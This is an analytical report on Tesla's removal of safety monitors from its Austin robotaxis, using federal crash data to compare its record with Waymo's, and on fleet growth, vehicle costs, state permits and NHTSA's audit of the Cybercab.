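Tesla stopped using safety monitors in its Austin robotaxis around early August 2026. Federal crash reports through September show no clear sign that the cars crash more often without them, and most of the crashes described in detail were slow and minor. But by then Tesla's cars had driven only about 2 million miles with no employee aboard, too few to show how often they will badly hurt someone. Waymo's cars have driven enough miles for a useful estimate, and they seem to cause serious injuries much less often than human drivers do. Waymo's cars have also broken traffic laws in ways that don't appear in crash counts, for example by driving past stopped school buses.

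### How Tesla removed the monitors

Tesla tested empty cars before it carried passengers without a monitor. In *Tesla starts testing robotaxis in Austin with no safety driver*, O'Kane (2025) reported on December 15 that the company was letting some of its robotaxis drive around Austin with no monitor. Passenger rides without one began on January 22, 2026. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said that a few unsupervised cars would run among the monitored ones and that "the ratio will increase over time", according to Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin*.

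Staffed Teslas still followed those first cars. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors' Are Accompanied by Cars* (Hurd, 2026) reported that Joe Tegtmeyer, the rider who had described the railroad crossing incident the previous summer, had filmed them behind his robotaxi the day before. An employee in a second car can see a mistake happen but can't prevent it without some kind of remote control. Cars following behind were therefore a weaker and more expensive safeguard than a monitor in the front seat.

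Hurd thought that a software update had given Tesla the confidence to take this step. Earlier versions of Full Self-Driving responded to certain errors by telling the driver to take over immediately. A recent version keeps trying to recover by itself, which a car with nobody in it has to do. Hurd's evidence came from a Tesla that had just driven from Los Angeles to New York without a human takeover. The feature came on twice during the trip and worked both times. That is encouraging, but two successes with a person at the wheel are weak evidence of how well the feature would work in an empty taxi.

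For months, most Austin passengers still rode with a monitor. Musk told investors in January that Tesla was being "very cautious" because it wanted no injuries, but that autonomy would increase dramatically every month. More than a month later, analysts from the investment bank Jefferies took 15 rides in Austin, and 13 had a monitor, according to Molla. By then, volunteers had identified eight unsupervised cars but had seen only one of them in the previous week. In mid-March, Electrek reported a single unsupervised car in a fleet of about 35, and it kept to a small part of the city.

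By June, only three of the 25 cars that Robotaxi Tracker was logging still had a monitor. The same project provides the best evidence for when the removal of monitors was complete. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* reported in August that all 170 Austin rides the project had logged over two weeks, in 54 cars, had no monitor. Cars that volunteers had earlier marked as supervised were now giving unsupervised rides, and riders on Reddit and X reported the same change. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, was more tentative on August 20. The two-week period puts the change at about the first week of August, or slightly earlier.

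If those 170 rides were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of Austin rides still had a monitor. The sample was not quite random, because the rides came mainly from people who log their trips in an app. The Next Web also noted that Ethan McKanna, who runs the tracker, had spent the summer as an intern on Tesla's Robotaxi team. Neither point gives much reason to doubt the result, because if many cars still had monitors, at least one monitored ride would almost certainly have appeared among the 170. Tesla still tests Cybercabs in Austin with steering wheels and people behind them, but those cars are not part of the passenger service.

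### One crash per 55,000 miles

Companies that run automated cars must report their crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order. They report most crashes monthly and more serious ones within five days. The order covers Tesla's Austin cars whether or not a monitor is aboard, as long as the automated system is driving.

Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*, published in January 2026, estimated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about once every 55,000 miles, with a monitor aboard for all of those miles. It divided a total of about 500,000 miles, read off a chart in Tesla's earnings report, by the nine crashes Tesla had reported in Austin from July to November 2025.

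Estimates of the fleet's mileage may be too high. If mileage grew steadily between Tesla's confirmed totals of paid miles for October 22 and January 28, the cars had driven about 410,000 miles by the end of November, or 46,000 miles per crash. Fortune (2026) later used an estimate of 800,000 miles and 14 crashes by mid-January, or 57,000 miles per crash. Tesla's own total for January 28, two weeks later, was 150,000 miles lower than that estimate.

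An error in the other direction could be larger. Robotaxis also crash without a customer aboard, so a fair crash rate has to include those empty miles. If Tesla's "paid miles" leave them out, the cars drove farther between crashes than Electrek thought. A reader's comment on *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) summarizes a study by Awad Abdelhalim of MIT, which found that Waymo's cars were empty for about 44% of their miles. If Tesla's cars were empty for the same share, their 55,000 miles per crash would become about 98,000.

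The choice of human benchmark matters even more. Electrek first used NHTSA's figure of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, which makes the robotaxis' crash rate nine times the human one. But people often don't call the police after they scrape a post or bump another car in a parking lot. When Electrek added an estimate of such crashes, the human figure became one every 200,000 miles, which makes the robotaxis' rate three to four times the human one. The second comparison is better because Tesla has to report crashes that an ordinary driver might not report to anyone.

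Fortune also used a benchmark from Tesla's own safety reports, one minor collision every 229,000 miles. By that measure, an average driver would have had three or four crashes in 800,000 miles, while Tesla's robotaxis had 14. DSHR's Blog argued that the right comparison was with taxi drivers, who in a New York study crashed a third less often than other drivers. However, national averages include much highway driving, where crashes are rarer per mile, while the robotaxis drove on city streets.

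The main weakness of Electrek's method is that a raw count of federal reports includes too many trivial contacts to show whether a robotaxi is safer than a person. In another January article, Electrek put Waymo at one reported crash every 98,600 miles. Compared with 200,000 miles for human drivers, Waymo would seem to crash twice as often as people do, although studies of injuries find that it is far safer. The count is more useful for comparing robotaxi companies, since they file under the same rule, but it still leaves out any crashes that Tesla's monitors prevented.

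### What Tesla had redacted

Until May 2026 the public could not tell who had caused Tesla's crashes, because Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the written account in every federal crash report as confidential business information. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, it was the only operator of automated cars to do this. Tesla argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if competitors could use the accounts to judge its progress. DSHR's Blog notes that Tesla had also quietly amended one report to add an injury that required hospital care.

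In May, Tesla refiled its reports with the accounts included. They covered 17 crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026, all with a monitor present, and can be grouped as follows:

| What happened | Crashes | Tesla's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 | 0 to 6 mph |
| The Tesla, driving itself, hit a fixed object or a parked vehicle | 5 | 1 to 18 mph |
| A remote operator drove the Tesla into an object | 2 | 8 and 9 mph |
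| A dog ran into the Tesla's path | 1 | 27 mph |
| The Tesla touched a curb after uneven pavement punctured a tire | 1 | 17 mph |

Electrek concluded that most of the crashes were not Tesla's fault, which it said it had suspected. That is right if the incidents involving the dog and the puncture count as not Tesla's fault. Drivers ran into the back of Teslas waiting at red lights and stop signs, a city bus sideswiped one, and a pedicab clipped another's mirror. In the worst crash by injury, an SUV hit a Tesla that was creeping forward at 2 mph while giving way to traffic, and the monitor later sought medical attention.

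The human average includes crashes that someone else caused, such as when a driver is hit at a red light, so the eight crashes that others caused should stay in the robotaxi count when the two are compared. A car that wasn't at fault may also have driven badly. A robotaxi that hesitates where other drivers expect it to go may make rear-end crashes more likely, a possibility Electrek raised about the crash that injured the monitor.

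In the five crashes that the software caused, the cars hit a metal chain across a parking lot entrance, a trailer hitch sticking out into the street, a wooden pole, the corner of a curb and the bed of a tow truck. Two of the crashes happened while the car was reversing. Electrek suspected that radar or ultrasonic sensors could have helped, which is plausible for small objects close to the car, but the accounts don't show whether the cameras missed the objects or the software misjudged the gap. In May 2026, eight months after the car in Austin hit the chain, a Tesla in Dallas drove into another chain across a parking lot entrance.

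### Crashes with no monitor aboard

Tesla told investors on July 22, 2026, that its cars had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", as Compton reported. The company did not define "notable", but it cannot have counted every crash as notable, because it had already reported several to NHTSA.

Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, gives the fullest count from the federal data. Tesla reported 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 through September 2026, 19 with a monitor and 24 without. The driverless crashes began in May, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September.

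Accounts of the first six crashes are public. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that in May a remote operator drove a car in Houston into a tree stump, a car in Dallas hit a chain, and a construction truck in Austin reversed into a Tesla behind it. In June, an SUV reversed into a Tesla in an Austin parking lot while a passenger was aboard. Tesla wrote that the robotaxi was stopped, but a data field in the same report lists it as backing up. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) describes the other two June crashes, in which drivers hit one Tesla waiting at a light and another parked in an alley. Other drivers therefore seem to have caused four of the six crashes.

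According to Motorhead, the driverless fleet drove nearly 2 million miles through September. It had 24 crashes, or about one every 83,000 miles. A count this small could easily vary by chance, so the 95% range for the underlying rate runs from about one crash every 56,000 miles to one every 130,000.

The cars crashed more often by this measure when they still carried monitors. Tesla reported 15 crashes through the end of January 2026 and had driven 650,000 paid miles by January 28, or about one crash every 43,000 miles. Removing the monitors probably didn't halve the crash rate. The software improved over the same months, and the two mileage figures may count different things. Tesla's safety report on driverless miles includes empty driving. If the earlier "paid miles" don't, and the cars were empty as often as Waymo's, the monitored rate becomes about one crash every 77,000 miles, and the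 difference nearly disappears. The record contains no evidence that removing the monitors made crashes more frequent, and little evidence that the cars became safer.

Motorhead takes a less favorable view of the trend, arguing that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles. Crashes rose from three a month to nine, but the driverless cars also drove much more. They had nine crashes in perhaps 450,000 miles by the end of July, then 15 in about 1.5 million miles in August and September. The rate improved from roughly one crash every 50,000 miles to one every 100,000. With so few crashes, that change could be due to chance, and late reports could still add crashes to September. It is too early to call the trend good, but these figures aren't evidence that safety is getting worse.

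The count of 24 crashes available in late November covered only crashes through September. Dividing Tesla's late-October figure of 3.3 million unsupervised miles by that count would make the cars look much safer than the data can yet support.

One of the 24 driverless crashes injured someone badly enough to need hospital treatment. Two of the 19 crashes with monitors aboard caused injuries, and one of those also involved hospital treatment. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight more crashes in the new Cybercabs, four in driverless cars in Austin and four in cars with human supervisors, in Austin and other cities. Most were trivial, such as a car hitting a pothole at 5 mph. The fastest was a 53 mph collision in Florida, for which Tesla listed the injuries as unknown. It happened during supervised testing, so it is little evidence of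 how safely the cars drive without staff.

### When staff drive the car from elsewhere

A remote operator can drive a robotaxi when no one is in the driver's seat. In July 2025 a Tesla in Austin stopped at the side of the street and failed to continue, so its safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took control, drove up a curb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another operator drove a stopped car into a construction barricade. In Houston in May 2026, a Tesla needed help to leave a dead-end street, and the operator backed or steered it over a grassy slope onto a hidden stump. Tesla's report on the Houston crash was the first in which it listed the driver as remote.

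Motorhead counts five such crashes through September. In at least four of them, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took over. The newsletter found no similar crash in more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, have filed since 2021.

That difference reflects how the companies use their remote staff. Tesla's operators steer and accelerate, while Waymo's only advise. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff nudge a stuck car forward at 2 mph, but the company told Senator Markey that it had used the tool only in training. Remote driving is hard because the video is delayed and the operator can't feel the car move.

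Electrek observed that all five remote interventions in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. That is inevitable, because companies file these reports only about crashes. Tesla's operators may have freed hundreds of other stuck cars without hitting anything. The five cases do show that the cars sometimes needed a person to drive them remotely, and that this help carries a risk. Without the total number of interventions, we can't tell whether five crashes is a good record.

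Motorhead argues that these cases cast doubt on Tesla's claim to Level 4. A Level 4 car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop without a person, but it can then ask for help. In at least four of the five crashes, the Tesla had apparently stopped before anybody took over. Still, a service that regularly needs remote drivers to finish its trips is less automated than the absence of staff aboard suggests.

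### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes comparisons of its crashes with those of human drivers. By early 2026 it claimed 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million rider-only miles, according to *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026). An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas (Kusano et al., *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025).

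Both results come from Waymo itself. They are still better evidence than any comparison of raw crash counts, because they count injuries, which people report much more reliably than scrapes, and compare Waymo's driving with human driving in the same cities. Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, reports a newer study that also found robotaxis safer than human drivers, with the widest gap in Phoenix, where Waymo has operated longest.

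Waymo's cars still have many crashes because there are so many of them. Alvarez counts 46 monthly crash reports from Waymo for June 2026, plus 22 five-day reports submitted in July. At its spring pace of 3.9 million miles a week, Waymo would have driven about 16.7 million miles in June. That is one reported crash every 360,000 miles, or every 250,000 if all the five-day reports also cover June crashes. Tesla's driverless cars averaged one every 83,000 miles through September.

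So Waymo's cars went three to four times as far between reported crashes as Tesla's. Electrek's figure of 98,600 miles for Waymo would make the two companies look nearly equal, but it covers Waymo's history back to its early years, and what companies had to report may have changed since then. The June figure is closer in time to Tesla's driverless miles, so I would give it more weight, though a single month is a small sample and the two companies don't drive the same streets.

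Waymo's account of a crash in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 shows how details can change the way a crash looks. One of its cars hit a child near a school. Waymo said the child had run into the street from behind an SUV and the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 before contact. Electrek reports that the child was all right. Using its own computer model, Waymo estimated that a human driver would have hit the child at about twice the speed. Outsiders could at least examine that claim, but nobody could do the same with Tesla's crashes at the time.

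### How many serious crashes to expect

A short calculation shows how little a small fleet's clean record proves. Suppose, as a round number, that an average driver is in a serious-injury crash once every 5 million miles. The expected number of such crashes is the miles driven divided by 5 million, and the chance of seeing none is *e* to the power of minus that number. The calculation for deaths is the same but uses the American average of one per 100 million miles.

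| Driverless miles | Expected deaths at the human rate | Expected serious-injury crashes at the human rate | Chance of none if the fleet drives like people | Chance of none if it is twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million (Tesla, through September 2026) | 0.02 | 0.4 | 67% | 45% |
| 3.3 million (Tesla, October 21) | 0.03 | 0.7 | 52% | 27% |
| 10 million (Tesla, December 2, if all were unsupervised) | 0.1 | 2 | 14% | 2% |
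| 127 million (Waymo, by early 2026) | 1.3 | 25 | almost zero | almost zero |

A fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 45% chance of driving 2 million miles without a serious crash. So even if Tesla had no serious crash by September, its cars could be much safer than human drivers, about as safe, or clearly more dangerous. Human drivers would have about 25 serious crashes in 127 million miles, so if a company had only two or three over that distance, luck would be a very unlikely explanation.

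One driverless Tesla crash in 2 million miles sent somebody to a hospital. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one such crash every 360,000 miles to one every 79 million, which is too wide to support an argument for or against Tesla.

Tesla's record is short, but if its cars caused a serious injury every 200,000 miles, they would almost certainly have caused several by September. The early fear that the cars would be plainly dangerous once the monitors got out has not come true. In July 2025, Understanding AI's *What I learned watching 78 videos from Tesla's Austin robotaxis* reached a similar view of the monitored cars, based on more than 16 hours of footage. It found that the cars drove smoothly apart from eight fairly minor mistakes, including one where a car drove the wrong way in an empty turn lane and another where a car's tire touched a parked vehicle.

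Smooth driving on ordinary trips is weak evidence of how a car will handle emergencies. Understanding AI describes 2022 research in which Waymo found that software trained only to imitate human drivers did well in common situations but made mistakes in rare, dangerous ones. Tesla has a lot of human driving data to learn from, but few examples of any one rare event. Serious crashes are likely to come from such events, and a fleet has to drive very far to encounter enough of them.

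Tesla would need about 15 million miles without a serious crash to demonstrate with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers. If all of its 10 million miles were unsupervised and it keeps driving about 1.1 million a week, it could reach that total in January 2027. To demonstrate a 90% reduction like Waymo's, it would need about 150 million miles without a serious crash, which would take more than two years at that pace. Each serious crash would increase the number of miles needed. A new version of the software or a new kind of car also makes older miles less relevant, and Tesla changed both in the autumn of 2026.

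Even Waymo has driven too few miles for a reliable comparison of its death rate with that of human drivers. Human drivers would have had fewer than three deaths in the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had driven by the end of June 2026.

The billions of miles that Tesla's supporters often cite were driven by customers using Full Self-Driving in their own cars, with a driver ready to take over. The record may also leave out some of the worst crashes. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office pointed out that Tesla collects the data over a cellular connection, so a crash that destroys the car's communication equipment may never be counted. Such omissions would matter most for fatal crashes, whose rate also takes the most miles to measure.

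### Dangerous driving without a crash

Crash reports leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. The clearest example in Austin involves Waymo. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and by November 2025 the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymos driving past one. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were traveling to and from school. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had done so and whether it had a software fix.

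Nineteen school bus violations by a fleet of about 200 cars is a serious and repeated failure, because the law exists to protect children who may run into the road. Unlike one human driver's mistake, a fault in the software that every Waymo runs affects the whole fleet until the company corrects it. Waymo's low injury rate doesn't excuse the violations, since its cars may be much safer than people overall and still worse than a careful driver around a school bus.

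NHTSA was looking into Tesla's driving as well. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter that the agency sent to Tesla on December 3, concerns allegations that cars using Full Self-Driving broke traffic laws. The agency wanted to know how well the software detects and responds to traffic signals, signs and lane markings. The investigation covers the software in customers' cars, whereas the robotaxis run a modified version, so whatever NHTSA finds may apply to them only in part. (The agency has separately opened an audit of how Tesla certified the Cybercab.)

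A passenger's video from August 2026 shows a driverless Tesla failing at a much simpler task. At a corner in Austin where plastic posts mark off an extended curb, the car crept forward, reversed, crept forward again and then drove through the posts. The Next Web reports that Street View images show the posts there since at least February 2024. The damage was slight, and a remote operator may have approved the move. If the car made the decision alone, it treated the posts as something it could drive through, even after hesitating. The same decision near a person would be much worse.

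Stopping can also endanger, or at least delay, the traffic behind. Two months after the San Francisco blackout that stopped Waymo's service, Tesla cited it in a filing to California regulators and argued that its own combination of drivers in the cars and remote operators in the United States was more reliable, according to DSHR's Blog. The argument is fair for Tesla's Bay Area service, because a human driver can treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign and carry on.

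Elon Musk said in April 2026 that Tesla's driverless cars in Texas could freeze at a broken traffic light, and they have no staff aboard to drive them through the intersection. In a citywide blackout, hundreds of them might need remote help at once, and Tesla has not published how many remote staff it has.

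## Whether Tesla can add cars faster and more cheaply than Waymo

Tesla can build robotaxis faster than Waymo, and if it meets its price target, each one will cost less than half as much as Waymo's. Neither advantage explains much of how its fleet grew in 2026. Tesla was already making about 4,500 cars a day when it had only 42 driverless cars registered in Texas. By December it had 1,958, mainly because it had become willing to run many more without staff. The next limit may be legal, since more than 60% of those cars are Cybercabs, and NHTSA is examining whether Tesla had good grounds to certify that they meet federal safety standards.

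Besides cars and sensors, a robotaxi company needs local testing, places to charge and clean the cars, remote staff and legal permission. A lack of any one of these can limit the whole fleet.

### Building the cars

Waymo buys its cars from other companies and adds its own sensors and computers. Its newest model, the Ojai, starts as an electric van built in Ningbo, China, by Zeekr, a brand owned by Geely. Zeekr ships the vans to Mesa, Arizona, where Waymo installs the sensors and computers, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build*. Waymo (2026) said in February that its Arizona factory was beginning to scale toward a capacity of tens of thousands of vehicles a year.

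Members of the public first rode in Ojais in May, in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Electrek's *Waymo starts offering rides in new Ojai robotaxi with 6th-gen Driver* reported that the factory would convert Hyundai's Ioniq 5 next. A second supplier would be useful because the US government is tightening its restrictions on Chinese software in connected cars, and a US senator has questioned Waymo's arrangement with Zeekr. Waymo planned to have thousands of Ojais on the road by the end of 2026, and had 447 on the Texas list in mid-November.

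Tesla makes its own cars, and a Model Y needs no extra sensors to become a robotaxi. The Cybercab should be even simpler to make. Tesla says the Cybercab has about half as many parts as a Model 3, and its body panels come out of the mold already colored, so the factory doesn't paint them. Workers build large sections of the car separately and join them at the end, which Tesla says makes the production line half as long. Pilot production of the Cybercab began near Austin in February 2026, and regular production began in April.

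Musk has talked of making at least 2 million Cybercabs a year, but most of the capacity for that doesn't exist yet. IT之家 reports that Tesla will phase out production of its Cybertruck pickup in Texas by late summer 2027 to make room for the Cybercab. Tesla will also spend €3 billion on its Berlin site, where a new plant could build up to a million Cybercabs a year once production starts in 2029.

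Outsiders can only guess at Tesla's current Cybercab output. Between September 3 and December 4, the number of Cybercabs on the Texas list rose from 45 to 1,224. That is about 90 a week, or roughly 4,700 a year, which is very low for a car factory. But Tesla may have built many of those cars earlier. When NHTSA opened its audit on September 3, it estimated that 1,000 Cybercabs were affected (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). If all 1,000 had already been built, they could have supplied most of the autumn's registrations, and Tesla needed to build only about 220 more.

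### What the autumn registrations show

Tesla added cars to the Texas list about twice as fast as Waymo from July 15 to November 17, with 1,332 cars (about 75 a week) to Waymo's 679 (about 38 a week). But Tesla keeps most of its driverless fleet in Texas, while Waymo was also supplying about 11 cities outside the state. Waymo's national fleet grew from about 3,500 in July to more than 4,000 in September, so it may have been adding cars at close to Tesla's rate over those weeks, or faster.

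The list doesn't show whether a car is new or was moved from another state. Waymo had 642 cars of all models in Texas in July and 874 Jaguars alone by November, so it must have added at least 232 Jaguars. Some may have come from cities that were receiving Ojais, the model replacing the Jaguar. Tesla doubled its registered Model Ys in three weeks, and the additional cars could have come from the factory or from its supervised fleet in California.

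The registrations, which include 285 Cybercabs added on Thanksgiving Day alone, are good evidence that Tesla can supply cars in large batches. But they are weak evidence that manufacturing put Tesla ahead of Waymo in Texas, because Tesla had the same Model Y factories in May, when it was far behind.

Registrations also don't show that Tesla can keep the cars busy. 金融界's *特斯拉得州Cybercab注册量达1107辆，感恩节单日注册285辆* (2026), a machine-written item on a Chinese financial site, reports that Tesla last counted more than 300 Cybercabs operating in Austin, in October. The Texas list had 319 on October 10 and 449 on October 21. Depending on the day Tesla made its count, between two thirds and nearly all of the registered Cybercabs were in service. Tesla has registered hundreds more since then, but there is no equally direct figure for how many of those are in service.

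### What a car costs

Waymo's Ojai has 42% fewer sensors than the previous system, though some accounts misreport this as a 42% cut in sensor costs. The Ojai has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, 23 sensors in all. Electrek reports that the previous system had 29 cameras and five lidars. A 42% cut to 23 implies that the older cars had about 40 sensors, so nearly all the sensors removed were cameras. newmobility.news' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026) applies the 42% to the cameras alone, but the number of cameras fell by 55%, from 29 to 13.

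The cost of Waymo's driving hardware fell by a larger percentage than the number of sensors. Waymo says the new hardware costs less than $20,000 per vehicle, under half the price of the old, according to newmobility.news. The company says that each new 17-megapixel camera covers more than an ordinary one could, that its own chips have replaced several separate components, and that lidar and radar have become cheaper across the industry.

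Estimates for the whole vehicle vary widely:

| Cost | Jaguar I-PACE | Ojai | Cybercab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base vehicle (The Next Web) | $75,000 | about $38,000 | – |
| Complete robotaxi, Morgan Stanley's estimate | about $200,000 | about $125,000 | – |
| Complete robotaxi, figures from Black and Shaikh | $150,000 to $200,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The parts of an Ojai add up to much less than Morgan Stanley's total. The van costs $38,000 and the hardware $20,000, which makes $58,000. The United States charges a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars, but The Next Web reports that Waymo imports stripped-down bodies with a taxable value of $10,000 to $20,000. The tariff therefore raises the total to between $68,000 and $78,000, close to Gary Black's $75,000. Morgan Stanley's figure leaves about $50,000 for installation and everything else. That is possible while the factory is making few cars,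 but the amount per car should fall as it makes more. If customs officials taxed the full $38,000, each Ojai would cost $18,000 to $28,000 more.

The Cybercab's $30,000 figure is a price target, and Tesla has not published what the car costs to make. Cars usually cost more to build when a factory is new, so the early Cybercabs probably cost more than $30,000 each. Tesla would still have a clear cost advantage over Waymo at $50,000 per car.

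This advantage looks smaller when spread over the miles a taxi drives. At Waymo's spring average of 1,110 miles a week, a car covers about 289,000 miles in five years, so the purchase price comes to 26 cents a mile for a $75,000 Ojai and 43 cents for a $125,000 one. A $30,000 Cybercab would cost 10 cents a mile if it drove as far, but Tesla's cars drove at most 688 miles a week in October, and at that rate it would cost 17 cents. Tesla would therefore save 9 to 26 cents a mile, or 3% to 10% of a fare of $2.73 a mile.

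Morgan Stanley's analysts reached a similar result for total operating costs in December 2025. They estimated 81 cents a mile for Tesla and $1.43 for Waymo, but expected Waymo's newer vehicles to lower its cost to between 99 cents and $1.08. That would reduce Tesla's advantage from 62 cents a mile to between 18 and 27 cents. Tesla's target for the Cybercab is under 30 cents a mile.

Cheap cars matter more to a company that wants a very large fleet. A billion dollars would buy about 33,000 Cybercabs at $30,000 each, but only 8,000 to 13,000 Ojais. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, so money is unlikely to limit it at its present size of a few thousand cars, but could at hundreds of thousands. The Cybercab has only two seats, so larger groups need a Model Y. Electrek points out that an Ojai holds more people than a Cybercab.

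### Preparing a new city

Before opening a city to the public, Waymo makes detailed three-dimensional maps of its streets and tests there with employees. If Tesla's software is as general as the company says, Tesla should be able to open cities much faster.

Tesla has opened new markets at about the same rate as Waymo. Waymo served 11 cities in May 2026, by Electrek's count, and 15 in October, according to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Tesla went from three unsupervised markets in May to eight in mid-November. Tesla's service areas are larger. Its eight markets cover about 1,600 square miles, while Waymo's 11 cities covered 1,400 in May with a fleet many times bigger. Tesla's number of markets also grew faster in percentage terms, but it had an easier choice of places because it could start with the most permissive states.

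New vehicles also take time to introduce. Tesla had run Model Ys without monitors in Dallas since April, but the Cybercab did not carry the public there until November 19, 11 weeks after it started in Austin. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy had told investors in October that the Cybercab would start in Dallas the next month, and this time the company met its schedule.

Bad weather can halt service even in cities where a company has prepared to operate. In May, Waymo paused service in five US cities after a software patch failed to stop its cars from driving into standing water, The Next Web reports. Waymo designed its new sensors to work in snow, which makes cities such as Chicago possible markets. Tesla's unsupervised markets are all in Texas and Florida, so its cameras have not yet been tested in driverless service during a northern winter.

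### Charging, cleaning and remote staff

Charging shouldn't limit Tesla's fleet growth soon. A Cybercab has a range of about 293 miles, so at 136 miles a day, the Austin average in the winter of 2025 to 2026, it would need a full charge roughly every two days. A thousand of them would need about 460 charges a day. If each charge took 45 minutes, 15 fast chargers running around the clock could handle them. In practice Tesla would need several times as many, because cars arrive in clusters and few would charge during the busiest hours. However, Tesla already runs a large public charging network.

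Each added car also needs somewhere to park and someone to clean it. Tesla was still seeking permits for a service center near Dallas in mid-2026. Waymo has had years to build depots, and Electrek reports that Waymo designed the Ojai with an easier-to-clean interior, faster charging and parts that mechanics can replace more quickly.

Somebody can drive a stalled Jaguar or Model Y out of the way, but a Cybercab has no steering wheel. The Austin Fire Department said this could make it harder to clear a blocked street, and its firefighters have trained to move the car with its touchscreen. Where that doesn't work, Tesla needs a remote operator or a tow truck. Tesla doesn't publish the size of its remote staff, so nobody outside the company knows how many people 2,000 more cars would require.

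### Permission in Texas and California

Texas used to let driverless taxis operate without a state permit, but its legislature changed that in 2025 with Senate Bill 2807. TxDMV announced in *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026) that applications for authorization had opened on April 21, five weeks before enforcement began on May 28.

The companies certify their own cars. A company that applies for authorization in effect declares that its cars are capable of Level 4 or Level 5 automation, because the Texas Legislature defined automated vehicles that way. It also certifies that they can obey traffic laws. According to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), each company must also file a plan with the state's Department of Public Safety explaining how firefighters, police and ambulance crews should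 deal with its vehicles. Since June, the public has been able to send TxDMV complaints about serious safety concerns.

Texas lets companies vouch for their own cars, so a company with vehicles ready can expand there quickly. Tesla could add 285 cars in a day without first showing the state evidence of how well they drove.

California approves robotaxi services in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and putting driverless cars into service. A company also needs approval from the state's utilities commission to charge passengers. Waymo has completed every stage, but Tesla has not, and its service in the San Francisco Bay Area still has a driver in every car.

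Tesla opened its Bay Area service in July 2025 and has extended it to 1,096 square miles, well over 1.5 times the size of its Austin area. Cheap cars help little there because Tesla has to hire more drivers with every car it adds. The Bay Area and Los Angeles are two of Waymo's biggest markets, and Tesla cannot offer driverless rides in either until it completes California's permitting process.

### NHTSA's audit of the Cybercab

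Federal law also requires every new car sold or used in the United States to meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Carmakers certify that their own cars comply, and NHTSA checks afterwards rather than approving designs in advance. Stan (2026) points out in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that Tesla used this normal procedure, and that the dispute is over whether it can cover a car without the controls that the standards mention.

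Several standards assume that a person is driving. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's briefing, lists three that a car like the Cybercab runs into:

- Standard 135 says that a foot control must operate the main brakes, and a hand or foot control the parking brake.
- Standard 111 requires rearview mirrors and a backup camera.
- Standard 101 requires hand-operated controls and lit indicators.

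Tesla's most obvious difficulty is the missing brake pedal. NHTSA confirmed in Trucks, Parts, Service's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement* (2026) that no standard requires an accelerator pedal.

NHTSA opened the audit on September 3, 2026, the day Tesla put the Cybercab into commercial service in Austin. A week later it sent Tesla a special order with 21 requests. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, reported that Tesla had to answer under oath and that incomplete or untruthful answers could bring penalties of up to $139 million. In one request, NHTSA asks which standards Tesla thinks don't apply to a car with no driver, and Lambert expects Tesla's answer to be the core of its defense.

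The argument has some merit, since a rule about a driver's brake pedal has little purpose in a car that nobody drives. NHTSA seems to agree on that point. In June it proposed dropping the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the limits on stopping distance, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. But the proposal also weakens Tesla's case, because NHTSA wouldn't need to drop the requirement for such cars if it didn't apply to them now. NHTSA also said when it announced the audit that existing standards remain in force until it finishes rewriting them.

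NHTSA's file describes the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" controls, and Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reports that the agency asked whether Tesla had certified the car with temporary ones. If so, the car might have technically met the standards when tested, but Rivers notes that other rules forbid a carmaker to disable required safety equipment afterwards.

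The public can't tell which argument Tesla made because the company marked its whole answer as confidential. Tesla had asked for eight more weeks to respond and got until October 30.

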